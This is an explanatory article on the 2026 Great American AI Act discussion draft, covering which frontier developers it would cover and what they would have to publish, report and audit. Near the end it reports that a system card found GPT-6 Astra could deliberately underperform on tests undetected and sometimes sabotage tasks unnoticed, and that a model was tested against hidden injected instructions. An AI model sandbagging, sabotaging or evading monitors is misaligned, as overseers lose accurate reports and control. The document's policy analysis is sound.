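# What the Great American AI Act draft would require of frontier AI developers

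## What is the Great American AI Act draft?

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is a discussion draft of a United States federal law on artificial intelligence (AI) and has no legal force. US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page text on 4 June 2026. It would require companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish information, report incidents and undergo outside audits. It would also protect workers who report violations and bar states for three years from regulating how AI models are developed. On 23 July 2026, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the provisions on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

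Four other representatives joined the release, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026): Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. With Obernolte and Trahan, the group has three members from each party. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, the text came out of months of intense negotiation between Obernolte and Trahan, and Obernolte had tried for months to get a Democrat to sign on.

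The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, which lawmakers publish to collect objections before they commit to a wording. The sponsors gave an email address for comments but did not say when, or whether, they would introduce a bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Only a member of the House can introduce a House bill, by placing the text in a box called the "hopper", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*. The bill then gets a number and goes to a committee. The cover page of *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) leaves the number, the committee and the bill's official purpose blank.

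### What is in the four titles

Title I, on the governance of frontier AI, fills roughly the first ninety pages. Besides rules for advanced models, it would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and require a study of federal pressure on AI platforms over speech. Title II, on the workforce, would fund AI education, improve federal data on AI and jobs, and make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff for which the law already requires advance notice. Title III, on cybersecurity, would keep a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats in force until 2035 and pay for security work on widely used open-source software. Title IV covers research and international cooperation, including shared facilities for testing AI systems and coalitions with like-minded governments on technical standards.

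Three sections of Title I, about 45 pages in all, contain most of the requirements the draft would place on developers of advanced models. The limit on the states takes up a little over two pages.

- Section 111 would have developers publish a report with each new advanced model and report serious safety incidents to the government. The largest would also have to publish, and follow, a plan for managing catastrophic risk.
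- Section 112 would have the largest developers hire a private auditor with a federal license, called an independent verification organization (IVO).
- Section 113 would forbid employers to retaliate against workers who report violations of federal law on AI.
- Section 121 would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

At least one other duty appears elsewhere in the draft. Section 311, in Title III, would require the largest developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

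The draft's central exchange is that developers of the most advanced models would accept federal duties (sections 111 and 112), and states would be barred for three years from imposing their own rules on model development (section 121). The heaviest duties would fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The bar on state rules would cover the development of any AI model, even though the federal duties would apply only to the most advanced ones.

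### Models, weights and computing power

A frontier AI model is a mathematical function that uses a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, using large amounts of data, to improve the outputs. The Great American AI Act draft similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns input into output. Anyone who copies all the weights can run the model without its developer, which is why developers would have to report the theft of weights, among other incidents.

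The draft defines a foundation model as one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition covers the model behind a general chatbot but not a model that can only look for tumors in medical scans.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the same developer. It measures how much computing went into the model, not what the model can do. 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold.

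### Preemption and sunset

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The US Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, so Congress can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar states from regulating a subject at all. Section 121 would bar state laws aimed at model development, but states would keep their general laws and their laws on how people deploy and use AI.

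The heading of section 121 refers to "federalization", and a document from Trahan's office used the same word for what would happen to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill itself does not distinguish between federalization and preemption, as Roll Call noted in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

Sections 111, 112 and 121 have a sunset, meaning they would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Without renewal, the transparency and audit duties would end on the same day as the bar on state law. The whistleblower protections in section 113 have no sunset.

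### The center that would run the system

The draft gives most of the administrative work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on frontier AI, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025.

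Congress has never authorized CAISI, and developers work with it voluntarily. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for example, have signed agreements under which CAISI evaluates their models before release, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Section 102 would give the center a basis in statute. The Secretary of Commerce would have 60 days to establish it and three more months to appoint a director. Most of the director's 27 duties would continue the kind of work the center already does: evaluations, research, and voluntary guidelines. The center would also gain a new regulatory power to license and discipline the private auditors, whose audits would be mandatory for the largest developers. It would receive the incident reports as well.

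The section authorizes $100 million for each of fiscal years 2027 through 2029. An authorization only permits a later appropriation, so Congress could provide less or nothing, though Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* described the section as appropriating the money. The center's statutory basis would end after three years, as would the duties.

In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI now appears on its website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

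Control over the center may be moving too. In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information. The report also said Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center about six months earlier. If so, the invitation predates the draft, which would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the director and requires only consultation with the White House science office.

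### Why the draft appeared when it did

Congress had already tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would have risked losing money from a $42 billion federal broadband program. Microsoft, Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

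Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a weaker version, but Blackburn then abandoned the deal (Axios, 2025). She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

The June draft appears designed to avoid the moratorium's fate. Its bar on state law would last three years instead of ten, cover model development instead of AI regulation in general, and not involve broadband money. Unlike the moratorium, the draft also offers federal rules in exchange.

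California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, later in 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Both laws put safety and transparency duties on frontier developers, so by June 2026 a federal bar on state rules would have displaced existing laws as well as any future ones.

On 2 June, two days before the draft came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before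 they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order and the draft overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. The order is about cyber capability and early access, and it relies on voluntary cooperation. The draft sorts models by training compute and would back its requirements with penalties. It also covers dangers beyond cyberattacks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, while the draft would put a Commerce Department center in charge. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, Axios reported, which made the draft's mandatory parts harder to win support for than the order's voluntary ones.

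### The sponsors' reasons

Obernolte and Trahan argued for the draft in an op-ed on the day of its release, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They call many of the state efforts serious, but argue that a person's protection should not depend on a zip code, because developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. They add that companies should not have to navigate dozens of legal regimes. Houchin made this second point more sharply in the sponsors' release, warning that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would set the country behind China. Trahan's statement in the same release begins instead with threats to security, safety and jobs that are "here and growing by the day".

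These arguments support different conclusions. Uneven protection is a reason for a federal law that applies everywhere, but a federal floor would fix it just as well and still let California require more. Only the burden on companies of following different state rules is a reason to displace state law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Whether the exchange is a good one depends largely on how much the federal duties would demand and how burdensome differing state rules are. The op-ed does not estimate that burden.

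The sponsors also argue that a framework for a technology that will matter for decades has to survive changes of Congress and administration, and that only a law written by both parties can do that. This argument fits awkwardly with the draft's main provisions, which expire after three years, though the time limit may have been one of the compromises needed to reach agreement. The sponsors also wrote that the draft "isn't a final product".

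## Which developers and models would be covered?

Under the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, a developer would have duties under sections 111 and 112 only if it and its model both met the tests in section 101. The model must be a frontier model, which the draft defines as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company must have trained or begun training such a model, and its gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, must have exceeded $50 million in the previous calendar year. A company with revenue above $500 million would be a large frontier developer, with much heavier duties.

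To be covered, a model must be general-purpose as well as large. A very large model trained only on DNA sequences would probably not be covered, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. Section 401, which sets up a program for testing AI systems, directs the agencies in charge to consider models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it does not require their developers to publish or report anything.

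### The compute test

A developer can count operations from its own records. Outsiders often rely on a standard estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is used because, during training, processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

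Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under it. But the developer's later training counts too. If the developer used another 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) on the 16-trillion-token model, the total would reach 1.01 × 10^26, and the model would become a frontier model.

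Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate should count only those. A trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 10^25 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens, a tenth of the threshold.

The 10^26 threshold also appeared in the since-revoked Executive Order 14110, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). Neither attaches duties to inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it, and the June draft does not count it. This leaves a gap because a model can often solve harder problems if it computes for longer. Citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, *Beyond Training* lists four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models,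 expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of inference. The draft partly addresses fine-tuning by adding a developer's later training to its total.

### How many models are above the threshold?

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders rely on estimates and projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by the start of 2030. The projection counts training runs, not the later versions that developers build on them. The number of companies would be smaller, since one company can train several models.

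Estimates for individual models are less complete. A list by Epoch AI that seems to end in mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25, but gives figures above 10^26 for only two: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, with a likely range of half to twice the threshold. In 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

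The draft's list of what developers must publish does not include training compute. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from a model's test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The public might therefore be unable to tell whether the developer of a model near the threshold had any duties.

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed compute threshold will cover more models each year. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) states that the Secretary of Commerce could update "key statutory definitions" by rule, but the draft does not expressly grant that power. It would let the Secretary, among other things, set criteria for when a modification is substantial. CAISI's director would recommend changes to the definitions of frontier model and frontier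 developer to Congress, starting by January 2028.

### The revenue test

The draft counts gross revenue of any kind. Some reports got this wrong. The website corsummit (2026), for example, described the $500 million as revenue "from AI products". The mistake matters most for conglomerates, which could have huge revenue but earn hardly any of it from AI. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, gives both revenue tests correctly.

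Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is. Using revenue also delays coverage. A company that trained a frontier model in early 2027 and earned $400 million that year, after earning almost nothing in 2026, would have no duties under sections 111 and 112 until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act later based its higher tiers on AI development spending over 36 months, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

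### Four cases

The largest gap in the draft's coverage seems to be companies that train large models but have little revenue. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $20 million last year. Investment is not revenue, so the start-up would not be a frontier developer unless an affiliate's revenue lifted the total above $50 million. It would not have to publish anything about the model or report the theft of its weights. The state laws set no minimum revenue for their basic tier, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. But section 121 would bar states from regulating the development of any model, so the start-up would escape state rules on development as well as the federal duties.

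A small AI unit inside a large group would usually be a large frontier developer once it trains a frontier model, because its affiliates' revenue counts too. A unit earning $5 million would qualify if the rest of its group earned $40 billion selling groceries. However, the draft defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition could leave out a parent company that owns the AI unit directly. Legal definitions of this kind usually cover direct control too, so the omission looks like a drafting error, but it could matter a great deal to a company deciding how to structure its AI business.

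The draft has no exemption for universities or other nonprofits. A large research university with a hospital can take in more than $500 million a year, so training a frontier model could make it a large frontier developer. The draft does not define gross revenue, so it is unclear whether research grants and donations count. The cost of 10^26 operations would keep most universities from training a frontier model. A university that only studies or uses someone else's model would not be a frontier developer.

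The hardest case is a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose weights the original developer has released for anyone to download. Suppose the original training took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company adds 10^23. The finished model is above the threshold, but the company did only about 0.05% of the training. The draft counts the original run together with later training by "the developer of such model", without saying who that is when two companies have trained it. Section 121 states that anyone who fine-tunes an existing model is a developer of the fine-tuned version, but only for the bar on state law. Section 101 has no similar sentence, which suggests that the fine-tuner has no frontier duties. It would still benefit from the bar on state rules about its fine-tuning.

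The law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that most companies that merely use AI would have no duties under the frontier provisions. Trahan's office also describes start-ups and open-source developers as exempt from the transparency reporting, but they are exempt only if they do not meet all the tests for coverage above. A company with $60 million in revenue that trains a frontier model and gives away the weights is still a frontier developer.

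### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of what developers would have to assess and publish concerns catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, as a result of a frontier model doing one of the following:

- giving help that is not publicly available with the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
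- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or intervention, or acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough, even if nobody died. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data or stolen trade secrets could count toward the $1 billion. The draft does not define "serious injury", "foreseeable" or "material", or set a probability above which a risk becomes material. The Commerce Department could issue rules on thresholds and methods for assessing these risks.

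Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft, unlike the state laws, does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Many small harms could therefore qualify together. For example, if a model working unsupervised could foreseeably commit 200,000 frauds worth $6,000 each, the total loss of $1.2 billion would be enough.

For weapons, a person can be in charge throughout, and what matters is the model's contribution. The phrase "not publicly available" clearly excludes a model that repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether the phrase excludes a model that gathers scattered published facts, puts them in order and corrects a user's mistakes, since only the facts are public.

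For cyberattacks and crimes, the model has to act without meaningful human oversight. This part of the definition would exclude a $2 billion attack in which a hacker directed the model at every step, but would probably include one in which the hacker named a target and left the model to work alone for a week. The distinction is awkward because the victims' losses could be the same in both cases, and the draft doesn't define "meaningful" either.

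Evading control can qualify without a crime or weapon, but it must still create a risk of harm on the stated scale. A model that evades a monitor in a harmless test does not qualify on that basis alone. The summary in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and harmful autonomous action but does not list evading control as a separate category.

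The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a developer would not have to treat a lawful military cyber operation that uses its model as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments, or unlawful federal activity. The definition also leaves out discrimination and loss of privacy, however many people they affect.

### Which duties apply to which developers

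The table compares three developers that have each trained a frontier model. Revenue is for the previous calendar year and includes affiliates.

| Duty | $50 million or less | Over $50 million, up to $500 million | Over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model (section 111) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents (section 111) | No | Yes | Yes |
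| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework (section 111) | No | No | Yes |
| Report catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models (section 111) | No | No | CAISI must provide a channel, but no express duty to use it |
| Hire a licensed auditor (section 112) | No | No | Yes |
| Give open-source maintainers access to models (section 311) | No | No | Yes, for models with cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities |
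| Pay fees to CAISI (section 102) | No | No | Yes, if CAISI sets them |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers (section 113) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The draft requires every frontier developer to report incidents and to report on new models, although Trahan's office lists incident reporting among the requirements for large developers.

### Access for open-source maintainers

Much of the world's software depends on open-source packages, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Their maintainers are often volunteers with little time to search for security flaws. Section 311 of the draft would have large frontier developers give eligible maintainers access to their models "for cybersecurity purposes". It would also authorize the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to give maintainers grants for security work.

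The duty applies to a "covered frontier model", meaning a large developer's frontier model that CISA's director finds to have cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities. Most general-purpose models can write code, so the capability requirement is easy to meet. Executive Order 14409 uses the same term for a different set of models.

To qualify, a maintainer must be based in the United States and look after a widely used package that CISA, after consulting CAISI, considers critical. The maintainer must also show that they could use the help effectively, and that either they need more resources or the package would benefit materially from automated scanning by a capable model. The location rule would exclude maintainers abroad even when American hospitals or banks run their software.

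Developers could place "reasonable controls" on access. The section does not require access to be free. It also does not limit the duty to models on the market, so it might cover unreleased ones. It contains no penalty for developers that refuse. CISA would have 90 days after enactment to write the detailed rules, and the section would lapse after three years.

### Fees to CAISI

Section 102 would let CAISI's director charge "reasonable fees" to large frontier developers and to the licensed auditors. The director would have to set the fees by formal rulemaking, and they could not exceed the cost of the center's work under sections 102, 111 and 112. That work includes general research, so developers could pay for it as well as for oversight of their own models.

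The money would go into a separate Treasury account, which the center could draw on without further approval from Congress. The center would then depend less on Congress to fund its $100 million yearly authorization. Its current appropriation is $15 million, according to Trahan's office.

The draft has no formula for dividing the center's costs among developers. If the center spent $100 million a year and recovered all of it equally from ten large developers, each would pay $10 million. That is about 2 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but a negligible share for the biggest technology groups.

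## What must developers publish?

Section 111 of the June draft requires two kinds of publication. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which is a standing set of rules on catastrophic risk that a company writes for itself. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, which describes one model.

### The ten matters in a framework

A large frontier developer would have one year from enactment to put its framework on its website, in a clear and conspicuous place. The framework must apply to each of the developer's frontier models and explain how the developer:

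1. incorporates national and international standards and recognized industry practice on reducing risk
2. identifies the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. assesses each model against those thresholds
4. uses the results to decide whether to deploy the model and whether to use it internally
5. uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds, and how well the safeguards work
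6. reviews and updates the framework, and decides when a change to a model requires a new transparency report
7. protects unreleased model weights from tampering and theft
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. makes sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out the framework
10. manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around an oversight mechanism

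A threshold here describes a capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and is separate from the compute threshold. Developers usually test for such capabilities by giving the model related tasks and asking specialists to judge the results.

None of the ten items directly requires the developer to explain how it reduces a risk once it has found one. Items 4 and 5 refer to "such mitigation", but the only earlier mention is of best practices for mitigation in general, so the draft may be missing a line. The definition of a framework fills most of the gap, because it covers protocols to "assess, mitigate, and manage" catastrophic risk.

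### Self-written rules with legal force

A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, in the words of Obernolte and Trahan. The compliance requirement would make the developer's own rules legally binding. If the draft required only publication, a developer could publish its rules and then ignore them.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to deploy any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen until outside experts have attacked the safeguards for 1,000 hours without defeating them. If the developer deployed such a model after 600 hours, it would break federal law and risk a civil penalty, even if nobody was harmed and even though no federal rule would mention 1,000 hours. A competitor that promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework could deploy a similar model after ten hours, and the government would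 struggle to prove a violation.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year, but needs to update it only if it considers an update appropriate. If it makes a material modification, meaning a significant change in how it assesses, mitigates or manages risk, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The draft does not require advance notice or approval, and it does not prohibit a developer from weakening its framework.

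The developer in the example could cut its requirement to 500 hours on 1 March, deploy the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. It is unclear whether this would protect the company. Section 111 seems to require a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the public version would still require 1,000 hours until 31 March.

### What the Commerce Department could add

Section 111(k) would direct the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with CAISI's director, to write the regulations needed to carry out the section. These may set thresholds and methods for assessing, mitigating and managing catastrophic risk, so the draft would not leave the thresholds entirely to developers. The regulations may also set the "minimum quality" of what developers publish.

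Commerce could therefore overrule a developer's choices. For example, it could make every large developer treat a certain result on a biology test as a sign of dangerous capability, or require a minimum amount of outside testing. It could also reject a one-page framework that covers all ten matters only in general terms.

But the draft allows Commerce to write rules on thresholds without requiring it to, and sets no deadline. To write one, Commerce would have to publish a proposal, take comments, and consult academics, companies, public bodies and the open-source community. The frameworks would be due after one year, and the whole section would lapse after three. If Commerce took two years to finish a rule, developers would use their own thresholds for the first year of the frameworks and the federal ones for the second.

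Section 111(k) does not expressly let Commerce block a release. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft as requiring disclosure instead of government approval before deployment. A rule that used a threshold to ban deployment would probably be challenged in court.

Even a willing Commerce Department would have trouble writing good thresholds, because it would need much the same methods as the severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports in OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal AI rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that those methods do not yet exist. Acting too early could make a poor test mandatory for the whole industry, but waiting would leave each company measuring risk in its own way, with results the public could not easily compare.

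### The transparency report

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Deploying means making the model available to third parties to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. It does not include internal use or giving outside testers access to assess the model, so a model used only internally would need no transparency report, however capable it was.

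Under the draft, these reports would be due from the day of enactment, up to a year before the first frameworks.

The first six of the ten items are basic facts about the model:

- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- each language the model supports
- each type of output, such as text or images
- the intended use
- any general restrictions or conditions on use

The other four concern risk:

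- each assessment of catastrophic risk conducted under the framework
- the results of each assessment
- the extent to which a third party took part in assessing the model
- any other steps the developer took under the framework

The draft requires "information relating to" these items, which gives developers a lot of discretion over how much detail to publish. A developer could publish detailed test scores and describe how it got them, or write only that it tested the model for help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable. Commerce's power over minimum quality would also affect this discretion.

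A developer would have to publish a new report for an existing model when it makes a substantial modification. The draft defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a new feature. So a developer that had offered a model only through its own website would have to publish a second report before letting people download the weights.

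Further training is a harder case because it could make a model much better at hacking without changing how customers get access to it, so it might not fit the definition. But the draft's definition of a frontier model suggests that further training does count as a substantial modification, since it lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with any "other substantial modification". The developer might also call the result a new model, which would need a report anyway, but the draft does not define "new". Commerce could settle the matter by rule. Until then, each large developer would apply the process described in its own framework.

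### Smaller developers without a framework

It is unclear how the risk items apply to frontier developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million. Their transparency reports must cover assessments conducted under "the frontier AI framework at issue", but the draft does not require these companies to have a framework.

On the most literal reading, a company with no framework has no such assessments, results or "other steps" to report. Its report could consist of the six basic facts and a line on whether a third party assessed the model. A similar company that had voluntarily written a framework would have to disclose much more, so the draft would give smaller developers a reason not to write one.

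The sponsors probably did not intend this. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists risk assessments and mitigation steps among what frontier developers must disclose, and makes no exception for smaller developers. Section 111(a) requires only large developers to have a framework, which weighs against reading the draft as implicitly requiring one of every frontier developer. The draft would be clearer if it required smaller developers to report any assessment of catastrophic risk they had made, whether or not they made it under a framework.

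### False statements

Section 111(d) would forbid a frontier developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, about the catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its published framework. A developer would break this rule if it found that its model could help make a nerve agent and then reported that it had found no such ability.

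The ban covers only transparency reports, not the framework itself, blog posts, interviews with the chief executive or testimony to Congress. Other laws, such as those on consumer deception and securities fraud, may cover some of these. A company whose framework misdescribed its practices would also breach its duty to implement that framework.

The draft exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption matters little for outright falsehoods, since a company can hardly lie in good faith. It could matter more for statements that create a false impression. For example, a developer might simplify a complicated test result for the public, knowing that some readers would interpret it too broadly, and still have acted reasonably.

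### Redactions

Developers could black out parts of their frameworks and reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Some redactions are clearly necessary, since a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could be dangerous. The trade secret exception is easier to abuse, because a company could try to use it to withhold its test methods or even its thresholds.

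A developer that redacts information would have to describe the nature of the redaction in the published document, justify it, and keep the redacted information for at least five years. No official would check redactions before publication. However, Commerce could set standards for the justifications, and a large developer's auditor would be entitled to unredacted material.

Unless renewed, the section would expire after three years, so the duty to keep the information for five years would apparently lapse before that period had ended for any document.

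### How one developer's documents compare

OpenAI already publishes both kinds of document. It uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, to comply with California's SB 53. The document also summarizes OpenAI's safety framework for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The table compares the *Frontier Governance Framework* with the ten matters in the June draft.

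| Matter | OpenAI's framework | What the draft would add |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Draws on ISO 42001, NIST's risk management framework and industry practice | Little |
| Thresholds | Three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | Little, though most of the loss-of-control tiers are still "exploratory" |
| Assessment | Tests before deployment, plus expert attacks on the model and other evidence | Little |
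| Decisions on use | No deployment if the remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels; approval of internal use "where applicable" | A decision process for internal use of every frontier model |
| Third parties | OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts | An account of how it uses them |
| Updates | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | A clearer process for deciding when a modified model needs a new report |
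| Security of weights | Encryption, monitoring, and access that needs several people's approval | Little |
| Incidents | An internal response plan, described in outline | Little |
| Governance | Names the responsible companies and some internal bodies | Little |
| Internal use | Covers "some cases" in which a model might circumvent oversight | All catastrophic risk from internal use |

OpenAI's document already deals with most of the list. This is unsurprising, because section 111 closely tracks the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, and those laws followed what the companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

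The largest change for OpenAI would be having to cover every frontier model it uses internally and all the catastrophic risks from that use, not just the risk of a model getting around oversight. It would also need to widen its description of severe harm, which mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The draft also counts serious injuries and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

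OpenAI also has an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote as its own policy. When it published the new *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said it includes practices beyond what the law requires. If the draft became law, OpenAI could presumably choose the new framework as its binding one and leave its other promises voluntary. The government might object that the Preparedness Framework also fits the draft's definition, which covers protocols for catastrophic risk whatever the company calls them.

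OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a model released on 3 September 2026, is a good comparison for the transparency report. A system card is a developer's public account of a model's tests and safeguards.

The draft would require the report itself to cover output types, each supported language and general restrictions. Some of these facts about Astra also appear in other documents. OpenAI's training data summary for European regulators describes Astra as a text-output model trained on multilingual data. In a post before the launch, OpenAI announced that access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would be more limited and would start with a group of testers.

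The card gives much more detail on risk. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its highest cyber tier in similar terms. If OpenAI were legally bound by that framework, it would have to report its assessments under those tiers, and readers could check them against the binding rules.

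OpenAI released Astra despite the "Critical" rating, after adding safeguards. These include encryption of saved versions of the model, monitoring that can alert staff to stop the model's work, and an alignment test the model had to pass before internal use. Reaching a threshold in a company's framework can therefore lead to more protection rather than prevent release, and the company judges whether the protection is enough.

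The card also reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The second loss-of-control tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to a model that can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI decides whether Astra's evasion is reliable enough to meet that description, and would still decide under the draft unless Commerce defined the threshold more precisely.

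The company Gray Swan tested whether attackers could misdirect Astra with malicious instructions hidden in outside content. The draft would require OpenAI to mention such help from third parties. Much of the rest of the card, such as the results on protecting teenagers, goes beyond what the draft would require.

OpenAI also corrected the card after publication, revising Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, on 22 September because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. An honest mistake like this would not violate the ban on false statements, even if it concerned catastrophic risk. The draft also does not expressly require developers to correct a report they later find to be wrong.

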